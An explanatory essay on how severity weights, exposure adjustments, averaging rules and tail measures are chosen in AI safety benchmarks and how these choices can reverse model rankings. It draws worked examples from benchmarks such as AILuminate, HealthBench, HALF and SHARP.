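# Severity weights in AI safety rankings: who chooses them and how much the rankings depend on them

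## What a severity weight is and how it can reverse a comparison

A severity weight is the number by which an evaluator multiplies each instance of a harm before adding different harms into a single safety score for an AI model. Without weights, slightly careless diet advice counts the same as telling a diabetic to stop taking insulin. The choice of weight matters most when people compare models, because for some pairs a different weight on the severe failures changes which model looks safer.

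The data for a safety ranking usually come from a safety benchmark. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a standardised test for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. In a safety benchmark, many of the tasks are prompts that invite a harmful answer, such as a request for help with a crime. A person or a second AI model grades each answer as safe or unsafe. The share of unsafe answers is the failure rate, and sorting models by failure rate produces a safety ranking. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), for example, ranks 13 models this way, from 1 for the least safe to 13 for the safest.

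*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) use pass-or-fail proportions as their main or only metric. These proportions can miss differences in severity. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, compared models trained to refuse dangerous requests with models trained to give whatever part of an answer is harmless. On openly malicious requests, the two approaches had similar failure rates, but the failures under the second approach were less severe.

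### Probability, exposure, level and weight

People often run four quantities together when they call a model "riskier" than another.

Probability is the chance that a model fails once a given situation has arisen. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested models on real cases in which doctors had asked specialists for advice, and found potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Those figures don't measure how often such cases come up.

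That separate matter is exposure, meaning how often a situation in which the harm could occur arises in real use. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot whose maker employs several of the paper's authors. Six contained suicide or self-harm risk. General-purpose models gave potentially harmful answers 18% to 52% of the time on a benchmark made up entirely of prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drug use, so those percentages are not rates per ordinary conversation.

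Yu and colleagues account for how often each category comes up by multiplying its failure rate by its share of logged real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm prompts and 4.9% of hate prompts, so its failure rate was about twice as high for hate. Self-harm came up in roughly 5 of every 10,000 logged conversations and hate in 14, so the adjusted figure is about six times as high for hate.

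Exposure can also outweigh every other factor when whole products are compared. In a worked example on American teenagers, Yu and colleagues looked at conversations about suicide attempts that had caused injury. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 gave substandard answers at the same rate, 12.5%, but the estimated monthly burden of potential harm was about 14 times larger for the GPT model because its assumed share of use was 59%, against 3% for Claude. Dividing each burden by the number of interactions reverses the order, giving about 0.34 for the GPT model and 0.5 for Claude. A parent choosing a chatbot should care about the burden per interaction, though a regulator worried about national totals might care about the monthly burden.

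Exposure can matter even when rates are low. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for the potential to leave users with distorted beliefs, or with judgements and actions that were not really their own. The most common severe form, distorted beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. A rate of one in 2,000 would still mean 500 conversations per million.

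"Severe" in that finding is a severity level, an ordered label such as mild, moderate or severe. Levels are often numbered. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) grades severity from 1 (no meaningful consequence) to 7 (death or permanent disability) and grades likelihood on a separate scale. According to Krisper's *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), car engineers following the safety standard ISO 26262 give a hazard three separate ratings, for its severity, the driver's exposure to it and the driver's ability to control it.

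A severity weight is what turns a level into a quantity. Bengio and colleagues define risk as "the combination of the probability and severity of a harm", which leaves open how to combine them. The usual answer is expected harm, the sum over all harms of probability times severity weight. For real use the probability has to be the chance per conversation, so exposure goes into the product:

expected harm per conversation = sum over harms of (exposure × probability of failure in that situation × severity weight)

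Researchers can measure the first two factors, at least in principle, but the weight is a judgement about how bad one thing is compared with another.

### Why level 4 is not twice level 2

The level numbers themselves cannot replace that judgement. Krisper explains why, using the psychologist S. S. Stevens's classification of measurement scales: an ordered scale permits only ranking. Finishing fourth in a race does not mean taking twice as long as the runner who finished second. Likewise, the numerals 2 and 4 on a severity scale only stand for words. Ratios need a scale with a true zero and equal units, such as weight or distance.

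Severity weights can differ greatly from level numbers, as official figures for road injuries show. *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), from FMCSA, the US regulator of trucks and buses, values each of six injury levels as a fraction of a death. Level 2 gets 0.047 and level 4 gets 0.266, which is 5.7 times as much. Level 1 gets 0.003, so one death counts as much as 333 minor injuries. Using the level numbers as weights would make one death count as much as six minor injuries.

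Some AI benchmarks do arithmetic on the levels anyway. In *SciHazard* (2026), a test of dangerous scientific help, the score of a response is proportional to a hazard level from 1 to 5, so a level 4 request counts exactly twice as much as a level 2 request. *MME-Safety* (2026) grades harms from 0 to 10, with 1 to 3 for minor and reversible harm and 7 to 10 for lethal or catastrophic harm, and proposes averaging the grades. One lethal case graded 9 then counts as much as three minor cases graded 3. That ratio is a side effect of the numbering, though someone might defend it. According to Yu and colleagues, only 36 of their 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those 36 give a principled justification for the distinctions.

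Others use only the order of severity levels, without assuming how far apart the levels are. *AI Harmonics* (2025) argues for this because annotators disagree, the distance between a psychological and a financial harm may have no meaningful size, and a ranking alone requires fewer assumptions. Doshi (2026), in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, scores each medical answer by its worst feature rather than the sum of its features, because severity is "ordinal, not additive". But it is hard to use order alone throughout an analysis. Doshi then averages the scores over three graders and 200 questions, and an average depends on the distances between levels just as a sum does.

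Severity order alone can give the wrong answer even where a common unit exists. Krisper repeats an example from the risk analyst Anthony Cox. One fault spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard that assigns risk from a grid of frequency and severity classes, both faults plausibly fall in the top frequency class, so the small spill is rated medium risk and the large spill high. Yet the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week. Spills can be compared in pounds, but most harms from AI models have no common unit, so comparing them requires a weight.

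### Two models and one weight

Suppose evaluators record 10,000 conversations with each of two models, in a fair sample of real use. Model A causes 300 minor harms and 1 severe one, and model B causes 100 minor harms and 5 severe ones. Let a minor harm have weight 1 and a severe harm weight w. We can fix the minor weight at 1 because multiplying both weights by the same positive constant leaves the order of the models unchanged, so only the ratio of the weights matters. The weighted totals are 300 + w for A and 100 + 5w for B.

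| Weight on a severe harm | Model A | Model B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a plain count) | 301 | 105 | B |
| 3 | 303 | 115 | B |
| 24 | 324 | 220 | B |
| 50 | 350 | 350 | neither |
| 1,000 | 1,300 | 5,100 | A |

None of these weights is absurd. Using the level numbers of a three-level scale as weights makes a severe failure count 3 times as much as a minor one. *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a benchmark for the security of AI-written code, uses a similar ratio, with a weight of 4 for a critical flaw and 1 for a medium one. Wu and colleagues count a severe medical error as 24 mild ones. If "severe" means a death and "minor" a scrape, the American road figure of 333 makes A the safer model, with a weighted total of 633 against 1,765.

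The two totals meet at w = 50, the break-even weight. The reason is easy to see without algebra: choosing A over B means accepting 200 additional minor harms to avoid 4 severe ones, which is 50 for each. In general,

break-even weight = (minor harms of A − minor harms of B) ÷ (severe harms of B − severe harms of A)

The model with fewer severe harms ranks higher if the severity weight is above 50, and the model with fewer minor harms ranks higher if it is below 50. This threshold is only as reliable as the counts, and severe harms are so rare here that one more severe incident for model A would raise it from 50 to 67.

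The break-even weight also depends on exposure. Suppose the 10,000 conversations came from a test set in which dangerous situations were ten times as common as in real use. The expected number of severe harms in real use would then be 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B, and the break-even weight would be 200 ÷ 0.4 = 500. An evaluator with a weight of 100 would prefer A on the test counts and B on the corrected ones. Because the formula multiplies exposure by weight, a tenfold error in either has the same effect on the verdict, and no one can tell from the final score which error was made.

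With three severity levels, two weights are free, so the models tie along a line of weight combinations instead of at a single break-even point. The ranking reverses when the weights cross that line.

### When no weight matters

Some comparisons don't need a weight. A model C with 80 minor harms and 4 severe ones beats B on both counts, so the formula gives a negative number and no positive weight can reverse the order. The general condition is called dominance. A model that is no worse on any harm and better on at least one wins under all positive weights.

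Some comparisons can be settled without an exact weight even when neither model dominates. Model D, for example, has 103 minor harms and 2 severe ones. It has more minor harms than B, so it does not dominate B, but both models have 105 harms in total, so the break-even weight is 1. Anyone who thinks a severe harm is worse than a minor one must therefore prefer D, no matter how much worse they think it is.

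Doshi compared three general models with three medically trained ones on six kinds of risky language. In two of the pairs, the medical model was better on some kinds and worse on others. OpenBioLLM, for instance, had lower average severity than its general counterpart on dosage instructions (by 0.169 points on a 0–5 scale) and high-alert drugs (by 0.086), but higher severity on overconfident claims (by 0.255). The two improvements also sum to 0.255. If we add up the points, which Doshi's own scoring rule avoids, and leave out differences too small to be statistically significant, the two models tie when overconfidence has a weight of 1, the same as the other two kinds. Any higher weight on overconfidence makes the general model better. For BioMistral, the same calculation gives a break-even weight of about 1.6.

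One response is not to combine failures of different severity into a single score. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) offers a small test set for diagnosing why a model failed. The set is explicitly not meant for ranking vendors or giving a general safety score, partly because a pass-or-fail label can hide whether the model was incapable, over-cautious or confused about whose instruction to follow. *LLM Harms* (2025) addresses the tension between rare severe failures and common mild ones by suggesting different thresholds for different settings, with zero tolerance for severe failures in critical applications. Both approaches are sensible for their purposes, but zero tolerance rejects both A and B, and a hospital that has to buy one of them still has to choose. If it cares only about expected harm, buying A implies a weight of at least 50 and buying B a weight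 of at most 50, even if nobody at the hospital states one.

How much this matters in practice depends on how often real comparisons lie near a break-even weight. Two studies give some reason to expect reversals in the middle of rankings. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six models under 12 wordings of the grading instructions. The safest and least safe models kept their places, while the reversals clustered among the four in between. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* found much the same pattern across different benchmarks. Neither study varied severity weights, but a modest weight can reorder models with nearly equal failure counts if their numbers of severe failures differ. The break-even weight for two such models is 1 when their total counts are equal, and A and B needed a weight of 50 only because their counts were 196 apart.

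The other question is whose weight to use when the weight changes the result of a comparison. Even if better testing shows that the break-even weight is 50, someone still has to judge whether a severe harm is worse than 50 minor ones, and the developer, the doctor and the patient may well disagree.

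## The weights in use, stated and unstated, and who set them

Most safety benchmarks have no severity weight that anyone deliberately chose. The main evidence is the review by Yu and colleagues, in which 79% of 210 benchmarks relied mainly or only on pass-or-fail proportions.

To find the benchmarks, they searched preprints and the main conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics for papers whose title or abstract paired "benchmark" with a word such as safety, bias or privacy. They read the results in batches. After 160 benchmarks they stopped finding new practices, but they continued to 210 to make sure. One author coded each benchmark on a fixed list of features, and a second checked the coding.

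Stopping once nothing new turns up is a good way to learn which practices exist, but it doesn't give a random sample. The 79% therefore describes these 210 benchmarks more reliably than it describes the field, and Yu and colleagues treat their exact counts as indicative. Still, if severity weighting were common in the field, the sample would have to be very unusual not to show it.

Of the 36 benchmarks with severity levels, 14 justify them with earlier research, industry standards or AI companies' usage policies. The other 22 rely on their authors' judgement or a language model's labels, or give no reason. Severity levels don't determine weights, even when they are well justified. A usage policy can justify placing bomb instructions in a higher level than insults, but it doesn't establish how many insults are as bad as one set of bomb instructions.

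### Stated weights: a fairness benchmark and a medical one

Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) set numerical severity weights in *HALF*. They tested eight language models for bias, which in most of their tests means that a model's answers change with a person's gender, ethnicity or age. They sorted nine uses of AI into three tiers, giving bias a weight of 3 in medicine, law, recruitment and mental health; 2 in education, recommendations and translation; and 1 in news summaries and general chatbots.

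Mekky and colleagues, all at a university in Abu Dhabi, chose both the tiers and the weights. They justify the tiers in fairly detailed terms, considering whether the harm is reversible, whether it falls on vulnerable people and how quickly it arrives. They also cite the EU's AI Act and guidance from the World Health Organization and the US employment regulator. The harm from a delayed cancer diagnosis may be irreversible, for example, while a student who gets biased tutoring will have other teachers. But none of these reasons justifies a weight of 3 rather than 10. The researchers acknowledge this and invite hospitals, schools and regulators to substitute their own weights.

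The weights also apply to each dataset rather than each use of AI. Medicine and mental health have two datasets each, while law and recruitment have one each, so medical bias has twice as much influence on the final score as hiring bias, even though both have weight 3. General chatbots also have two datasets, so they have the same total influence as education, which is in the tier above.

Mekky and colleagues report that harm weighting changes the ranking substantially, with GPT-4.1 dropping from second place. However, the unweighted scores they print don't match the plain averages of the 12 dataset scores in the same table. For GPT-4.1 they print 60.3, and the plain average is 48.6. Recomputing both columns from the dataset scores gives a much smaller effect (higher is fairer):

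| Model | Equal weights | Weights 3:2:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 60.9 | 60.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 56.6 | 58.0 |
| o4-mini | 55.5 | 58.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 52.7 | 52.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.6 | 47.6 |
| LLaMA 3B | 45.8 | 44.1 |
| LLaMA 8B | 42.7 | 41.7 |
| LLaMA 1B | 42.5 | 43.4 |

Only two neighbouring pairs change places, o4-mini with GPT-4.1-mini and LLaMA 1B with LLaMA 8B. This is partly because half of the datasets are in the severe tier, so a weight of 3 raises that tier's share of the score only from a half to two-thirds. If the moderate weight stays halfway between the other two, o4-mini and GPT-4.1-mini tie at a severe weight of about 1.9.

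Doctors set the weights in HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of health advice. For each of 5,000 conversations, doctors wrote criteria describing what a good or bad reply would contain, and gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points according to how important they thought it was. A reply's score is the points it earns divided by the most it could have earned.

This scheme is much finer than 3:2:1, and people who know the subject choose the numbers. But each score is divided by the maximum for that conversation, so a point's value varies. A dangerous statement with −8 points subtracts 40% of the maximum score in a conversation where the good criteria add up to 20 points, and 10% where they add up to 80. A reply can also offset the dangerous statement by earning 8 points for thoroughness.

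### Severity levels without weights

OpenAI has also graded severity without attaching weights. Yuan and colleagues had a reasoning model grade the harmfulness of each response from 0 (negligible) to 3 (high). The grader's instructions are to identify the type of harm, consider how likely it is and how severe it would be, and output a single digit. The grader doesn't see OpenAI's content policy.

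That digit mixes severity with likelihood. A response is "high" if the worst harm would be severe, or if a moderate harm is likely. It is "negligible" if the worst harm would be minor, or if any harm is extremely unlikely. Taken literally, these definitions make a response with a tiny chance of contributing to a catastrophe both "high" and "negligible". Using the grades directly in an expected-harm formula would also count likelihood twice.

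Yuan and colleagues mostly avoid choosing severity weights by reporting how many unsafe responses fall into each severity level. On questions related to biological risks, 42.7% of the unsafe responses from o3, an older model, were of moderate or high severity, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. Their main safety score is still 0 or 1 for each response.

Severity does become a number during training. One reward model gives each response a safety score from 0 to 1, with 0 for severe or definite violations and intermediate values for minor ones. Another scores helpfulness from 0 to 1, and the final reward is the product of the two scores. Unlike in HealthBench, helpfulness therefore can't compensate for a severe violation. But a safe, completely useless answer also gets a reward of zero, the same as a severe violation. Two severe violations also get the same reward even if one could kill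 a single person and the other thousands.

In a separate check, Yuan and colleagues asked human reviewers to rate responses from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe) by their own standards. The average was 2.46 for o3 and 2.59 for GPT-5 Thinking. This average contains weights, because the step from "unsafe" to "borderline unsafe" counts as much as the step from "borderline safe" to "safe".

In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Microsoft researchers Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) merged neighbouring grades of the 0–7 severity scale in Microsoft's content filter into safe, low, medium and high. Human annotators labelled 1,250 responses from two OpenAI models for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. A response's overall level is its highest level in any of the four categories. This rule uses only the order of the levels, so it needs no weights between them. But it gives every harm other than the worst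 a weight of zero, so a response with low-level hate and low-level violence counts the same as one with low-level hate alone.

The annotators rated 95 harmful responses as low severity, 39 as medium and 7 as high. Hu and colleagues don't add these up. If they did, the seven high responses would make up 5% of the total in a plain count, but 59% with weights of 1, 10 and 100. Mislabelling a single low response as high would then add 99 points, more than all 95 low responses contribute together.

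Mislabelling is a concern when a model assigns the levels. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-5 grade the same responses, it matched 48% of the human annotators' harm labels, and 77% of the harm labels it gave were false alarms. OpenAI's grader used different instructions, and its human reviewers agreed with it that GPT-5 Thinking fails less severely than o3. OpenAI's result is therefore probably right in broad direction, but multiplying model-assigned levels by large weights would be unwise.

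### AILuminate: every violation counts once

AILuminate, from the industry and academic consortium MLCommons, is one of the more prominent attempts at a standard safety grade. Version 1.0 has 12 hazard categories, each with 1,000 official test prompts (*AILuminate*, 2025). A model's score is the percentage of all its responses that violate the rules, so each violation has weight 1.

MLCommons turns that percentage into a grade by comparing it with a reference score, which is the worse of the scores from the two best-scoring models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and fairly open weights. On its published scale, a model with more than three times the reference's violations is Poor, one with 1.5 to three times is Fair, one with half to 1.5 times is Good, and one with less than half is Very Good. Excellent requires violations in fewer than 0.1% of responses, regardless of the reference.

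These grades measure only how often a model responds unsafely, though the wording of an earlier version made this easy to miss. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) rated a model "high risk" if it gave at least four times as many unsafe responses as the reference, even if all of those responses were mild.

Some violations are very mild. Under the version 1.0 rules, telling someone when and how to vote is a violation if the answer has neither a disclaimer nor a link to an official source, and so is helping someone make nerve gas. A model with 240 violations gets the same overall grade whether they are all missing disclaimers or all help with weapons.

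MLCommons has a partial defence, because it states that its list of hazards isn't meant for assessing the risk of actual harm and it publishes a separate grade for each hazard. A buyer who cares mostly about weapons can look at the weapons grade. But MLCommons also offers the overall grade to non-technical people deciding whether to buy or release a system, and they are probably the least likely to check the separate grades.

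Members of an MLCommons working group set these rules. According to *AILuminate*, they came from several countries but wrote the rules in line with US cultural norms, and there was no public comment period.

Graders collect more information under the newer rules, version 1.4. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) applies these rules to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Graders give each response two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for how much practical help it gives. Separate rules for each hazard then convert the scores into a single verdict, violating or not violating, which discards most of the information.

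Keeping the scores is somewhat useful, since two graders can reach the same verdict for different reasons, and MLCommons can change the threshold for a violation without changing the grading instructions. But the final rates still give each violation weight 1. Adding up the 0–2 scores wouldn't produce severity weights either, because the score for practical help measures how useful the response is to the wrongdoer, not how bad the result would be. Detailed help with film piracy or a nerve agent would get a 2 in either case.

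### Weights that nobody states

A score without stated weights still has implicit ones, and how the results are averaged can determine them. Suppose a benchmark has 80 questions about insults and 20 about self-harm, and two models fail as follows.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Insult failures (of 80) | 8 (10%) | 16 (20%) |
| Self-harm failures (of 20) | 6 (30%) | 2 (10%) |
| Average over questions | 14% | 18% |
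| Average over categories | 20% | 15% |

Model P has 8 fewer insult failures than model Q, and Q has 4 fewer self-harm failures than P. Averaging over questions gives every failure the same weight, so P looks safer. Averaging over categories gives a self-harm failure four times the weight of an insult failure, because there are a quarter as many self-harm questions, so Q looks safer. The models would tie if a self-harm failure had twice the weight of an insult failure.

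Neither average reflects a judgement about self-harm. If there were another 60 self-harm questions and the failure rates stayed the same, Q would rank as safer on both averages. The number of questions, which might depend on budget or on which questions are easy to think of, would have determined which model ranked as safer.

AILuminate avoids the discrepancy by using the same number of prompts for each hazard. The list of hazards then determines the weights. Weapons of mass destruction and intellectual property are each one of 12 categories, so each has a twelfth of the score. If MLCommons divided weapons into chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive, with 1,000 prompts each, weapons would have five-sixteenths. Maple and colleagues dropped the category for specialised advice because someone using a jailbreak is already ignoring disclaimers. That is a reasonable decision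 about what to test, and it also raised every remaining category's share from a twelfth to an eleventh.

If a benchmark has no questions about a harm, that harm has zero weight in its score. AILuminate 1.0 doesn't test for bias or check whether medical advice is correct, so a reply that recommends the wrong dose can pass if it includes a disclaimer.

Categories with equal numbers of questions can still have unequal influence on the ranking. If every model refuses every question about weapons, those questions add no failures, and the ranking depends entirely on the other categories. Maple and colleagues found that prompts about child sexual exploitation and indiscriminate weapons rarely produced unsafe responses until someone added a jailbreak. So the hazards that most people would weight most heavily may affect the ranking least on a test without jailbreaks.

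The choice of prompts affects this too. For the jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons kept only prompts that at least two of 12 models had answered unsafely, preferred those that most models had answered safely, and had reviewers pick 24 per hazard. This makes sense for measuring what a jailbreak changes, but the failure rates therefore come from prompts chosen partly for being neither too easy nor too hard.

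Scoring partial failures involves a similar choice. AIR 2024, a benchmark that takes its categories from government regulations and company policies, scores a response 0 for complying with a harmful request, 0.5 for an ambiguous answer and 1 for refusing. Its main result, according to Yu and colleagues, is the percentage of responses that score 1. An ambiguous answer therefore counts the same as full compliance in that result, despite its score of 0.5.

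### Exposure as a further multiplier

Weighting failure rates by how often each topic comes up multiplies any weights a score already has. Yu and colleagues did this using AIR 2024's refusal rates for 20 models, most of them from 2024, on four kinds of harmful prompt. They took the frequencies from WildChat, a collection of about a million logged chatbot conversations. Out of every 10,000 conversations, sexual content comes up in 593, violence or extremism in 79, and self-harm in 5. At equal failure rates, sexual content therefore contributes about 119 times as much to the score as self-harm.

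They write that this adjustment preserves the ranking of models. That is true within each category, where every model's failure rate has the same multiplier, but not necessarily for the total. Recomputing the products from the refusal rates and adding them up reverses the order of Claude 3 Opus and the small Llama 3 8B:

| | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average refusal rate, categories weighted equally | 85.1% | 82.9% |
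| Estimated failures per 10,000 conversations: sexual content | 185.0 | 117.4 |
| Violence or extremism | 13.6 | 16.4 |
| Hate | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Self-harm | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 200 | 137 |

Opus does better on three of the four topics, but Llama does better on sexual content, which makes up most of the total, so Llama has fewer failures overall. That doesn't show that Llama is safer, because the total still gives every failure the same severity weight, and many people would say that writing forbidden erotica is less bad than encouraging self-harm or violence. Per 10,000 conversations, Llama has about 68 fewer failures on sexual content, and Opus has about 4.4 fewer on the other three topics combined. Opus therefore ranks ahead if failures on those three topics are weighted more than about 15 times as heavily as failures on sexual content.

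The exposure figures are also rough. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat has sampling bias, and a conversation with sexual content may be much milder than the benchmark's prompts. If so, the estimate for sexual content is too high, and the true break-even weight is lower than 15.

Yu and colleagues also estimate the dollar cost of one harm, copyright infringement by GPT-4 Turbo on a platform with about 3.65 million queries a year. They multiply the number of queries by the failure rate on a benchmark (0.6%), the share of queries that follow known jailbreak patterns (1%), the share of alleged infringements that reach court (0.2%) and a typical US damages award ($31,591). The result is on the order of $10,000 a year.

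In this calculation, judges and juries set the severity weight, and copyright owners influence it by deciding whether to sue. An infringement that never reaches court counts as zero, no matter how much it cost the owner. Counting it as zero is appropriate for a company estimating its legal bills, but not for comparing how much harm two models do. The typical award is also an average on a logarithmic scale, whereas expected losses require the ordinary average, which is considerably higher when awards range from hundreds of dollars to millions.

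### Weighting by severity and exposure together

The example on American teenagers combines stated severity weights with exposure. Yu and colleagues took a clinical scale that grades how urgently a young person needs help, from 0 to 3, and used experts' judgements to convert its levels to weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Level 3, the most urgent, therefore counts 10 times as much as level 1. It would count only 3 times as much if the level numbers were used as weights.

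To calculate exposure, they multiplied an estimate of how many American teenagers have used generative AI for mental-health advice (5.4 million) by an assumed number of conversations per month, each product's reach among teenagers and how common each problem is. A language model then graded the responses on five counselling skills. Its grades exactly matched an expert's on 77% of the 30 items the expert checked.

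This calculation gave GPT-5.6 Sol about 14 times the monthly burden of Claude Sonnet 5 at the same rate of substandard answers. The difference in reach alone would make the burden about 20 times as large, but GPT-5.6 Sol's burden per conversation was roughly a third lower. Two models with the same rate of substandard answers can differ in burden per conversation because the burden also depends on how far each answer falls short.

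The calculation assumes that users of every product discuss these problems equally often, so the 14-fold figure mostly reflects how many teenagers use each chatbot. A third model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, had the lowest rate of substandard answers, 9.7%, but about seven times Claude's burden. Its figures are less reliable, because its listed share of use, 10%, is too low to produce the number of interactions listed for it in the same table.

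### Should a model rank lower for having more users?

A ranking by total burden is the wrong guide for someone choosing between models. It puts Claude Sonnet 5 well ahead of the GPT model, but if teenagers moved from ChatGPT to Claude as a result, the total burden would go up, because on these figures the GPT model does less harm per conversation. Such a ranking also creates odd incentives, since a company could improve its position by losing customers, or by selling the same model under two names, each with half the users.

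Total burden is useful for deciding which company to inspect first. A regulator with time to inspect only one should probably choose the one where a fix would prevent the most harm. Cutting the burden per conversation by a tenth would prevent about 14 times as much harm at ChatGPT as at Claude. Yu and colleagues present their indicator as a tool for both prioritisation and comparison, but the case for prioritisation is much stronger.

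A better argument for counting users is that some harms may grow faster than the number of people exposed. Yu and colleagues suggest that doubling the failure rate on extremism could more than double the damage, because such harms spread through social networks. The same might be true of doubling the number of users, in which case the same flaw would do more harm per user in a more popular model. That would be a reason to raise the severity weight for those harms, but not to multiply every harm by market share. For example, a bad answer to a teenager who has attempted suicide does the same harm however many other teenagers use the chatbot.

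A ranking should account for how often each topic comes up, which is separate from how many users a model has. A comparison needs to use the same mix of topics for both models, preferably the mix expected by the person choosing between them. A company that designs a chatbot for lonely teenagers is partly responsible for how often self-harm comes up, so a ranking of finished products could reasonably lower the company's score for that. But a school choosing an underlying model has its own mix of topics, whatever other customers use the model for. If the other topics are as common as in WildChat and every failure has equal weight, Claude 3 Opus ranks above Llama 3 8B when sexual content comes up in fewer than about 38 of every 10,000 conversations. A school that filters out most sexual requests before they reach the model could easily be below that.

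## How rare catastrophes are scored

Evaluators can't score a catastrophe by counting if no test has ever recorded one. They need an estimate of its probability and a rule for weighing it against everyday harms. An expected-harm score gives the catastrophe a large weight and adds it to the same sum as everything else. A tail measure scores only the worst outcomes. Under a threshold, evaluators leave catastrophic risk out of the sum and fail any model that exceeds the limit, however well it does otherwise.

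### Expected harm and tail measures

Expected harm is calculated by multiplying each outcome's severity weight by its probability. If a disaster has weight 1 million and a minor harm has weight 1, a one-in-a-million chance of the disaster counts exactly as much as one certain minor harm. The main objection to this method is that the average can look good even when a few outcomes are terrible.

The most common tail measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which comes from finance. At the 95% level, it is the average harm over the worst 5% of outcomes. Suppose two models each give 100 answers, all harmless except for five from the first model with a harm score of 10 and 50 from the second with a score of 2. The first model has an average of 0.5 and a CVaR of 10, while the second has an average of 1 and a CVaR of 2. The first model therefore ranks as safer by average harm but less safe by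 CVaR.

CVaR still requires severity weights, because someone has to score the answers before averaging the worst ones. It also doesn't necessarily change the exchange rate. Take models A and B from the earlier example, with 300 minor harms and 1 severe one for A, and 100 minor and 5 severe for B, each in a separate conversation. The worst 5% of 10,000 conversations is 500, which includes every harmful conversation for both models. CVaR is then just the weighted total divided by 500, and the break-even weight is still 50. A narrower tail gives a different answer:

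| Share of conversations in the tail | Break-even weight on a severe harm |
|---|---|
| Worst 5% | 50 |
| Worst 2% | about 25 |
| Worst 1% | 1 |

When the score covers only the worst 1%, A is safer at any weight above 1, because most of its minor harms drop out. Whoever picks the percentage is therefore also choosing how much minor harms count relative to severe ones, perhaps without realising it.

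CVaR also gives catastrophes no special treatment. At the 95% level, it multiplies the contribution of every harm in the worst 5% by 20 compared with the ordinary average, including that of a one-in-a-million disaster.

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) applied CVaR to 11 language models, each of which answered the same 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects. Three language models, two of them also among the 11 tested, graded every answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. The grades run from 0 to 1, with higher grades being worse, and the researchers combined them on a logarithmic scale where going from 0.9 to 0.99 adds as much as going from 0 to 0.9. This scale gives extra weight to the worst grades even before CVaR is calculated. CVaR is the average combined score over each model's worst 45 or so prompts.

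The ordering by CVaR is almost the same as the ordering by averages. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet change places:

| | Average | CVaR (worst 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.78 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.50 |

The rankings by average and by tail differ in the order of only one pair of models out of 55. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings and runs from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical), is 0.96. The confidence intervals of the two models that swap places overlap on both measures, so the swap could be noise. Removing either the Claude or the Gemini grader lowered tau to 0.89, which means three reversed pairs, so the choice of graders mattered somewhat more than the choice between the average and the tail.

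Abhishek and colleagues go further, writing that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in the tail, but no two models in their results do. Their example of a changed decision is GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek, but these rank seventh and eighth on both measures. The tail scores also vary less than the averages, by a factor of 5 between the best and worst models compared with 14.

The two rankings agree partly because the worst prompts already have a lot of influence on the average, accounting for about half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's total and a fifth of Llama 3.1 405B's. CVaR could still matter for models whose failures are distributed very differently. But the study provides little evidence about rare catastrophes, since one answer to each of 901 prompts would almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in 100,000 answers.

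### Thresholds

Abhishek and colleagues also suggest excluding any model whose CVaR is above a chosen limit, whatever its average, but they don't propose a limit. With a limit of 4, five of the 11 models would pass, though the confidence intervals for three of them extend above 4.

AI companies have based thresholds for catastrophic risk on what a model can do rather than on its scores for everyday harms. For example, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, defined capability levels and the protections each one required, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. AGORA's summary of the October 2024 version, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, lists help with developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear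 weapons among the capabilities that required stricter protections.

Under this approach, no number of good answers can make up for missing protections. A model that could help build a biological weapon would need the stricter protections even if it gave better medical advice than any other model.

Anthropic has since changed the policy substantially. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, consists mainly of recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and risk reports with external review, with notes on the old safety levels in an appendix. Anthropic still judges catastrophic risk separately rather than adding it to minor harms, but this judgement is less of a fixed threshold than the earlier list of levels with a commitment to pause. GovAI describes frameworks of this kind as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act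 and the EU's AI Act.

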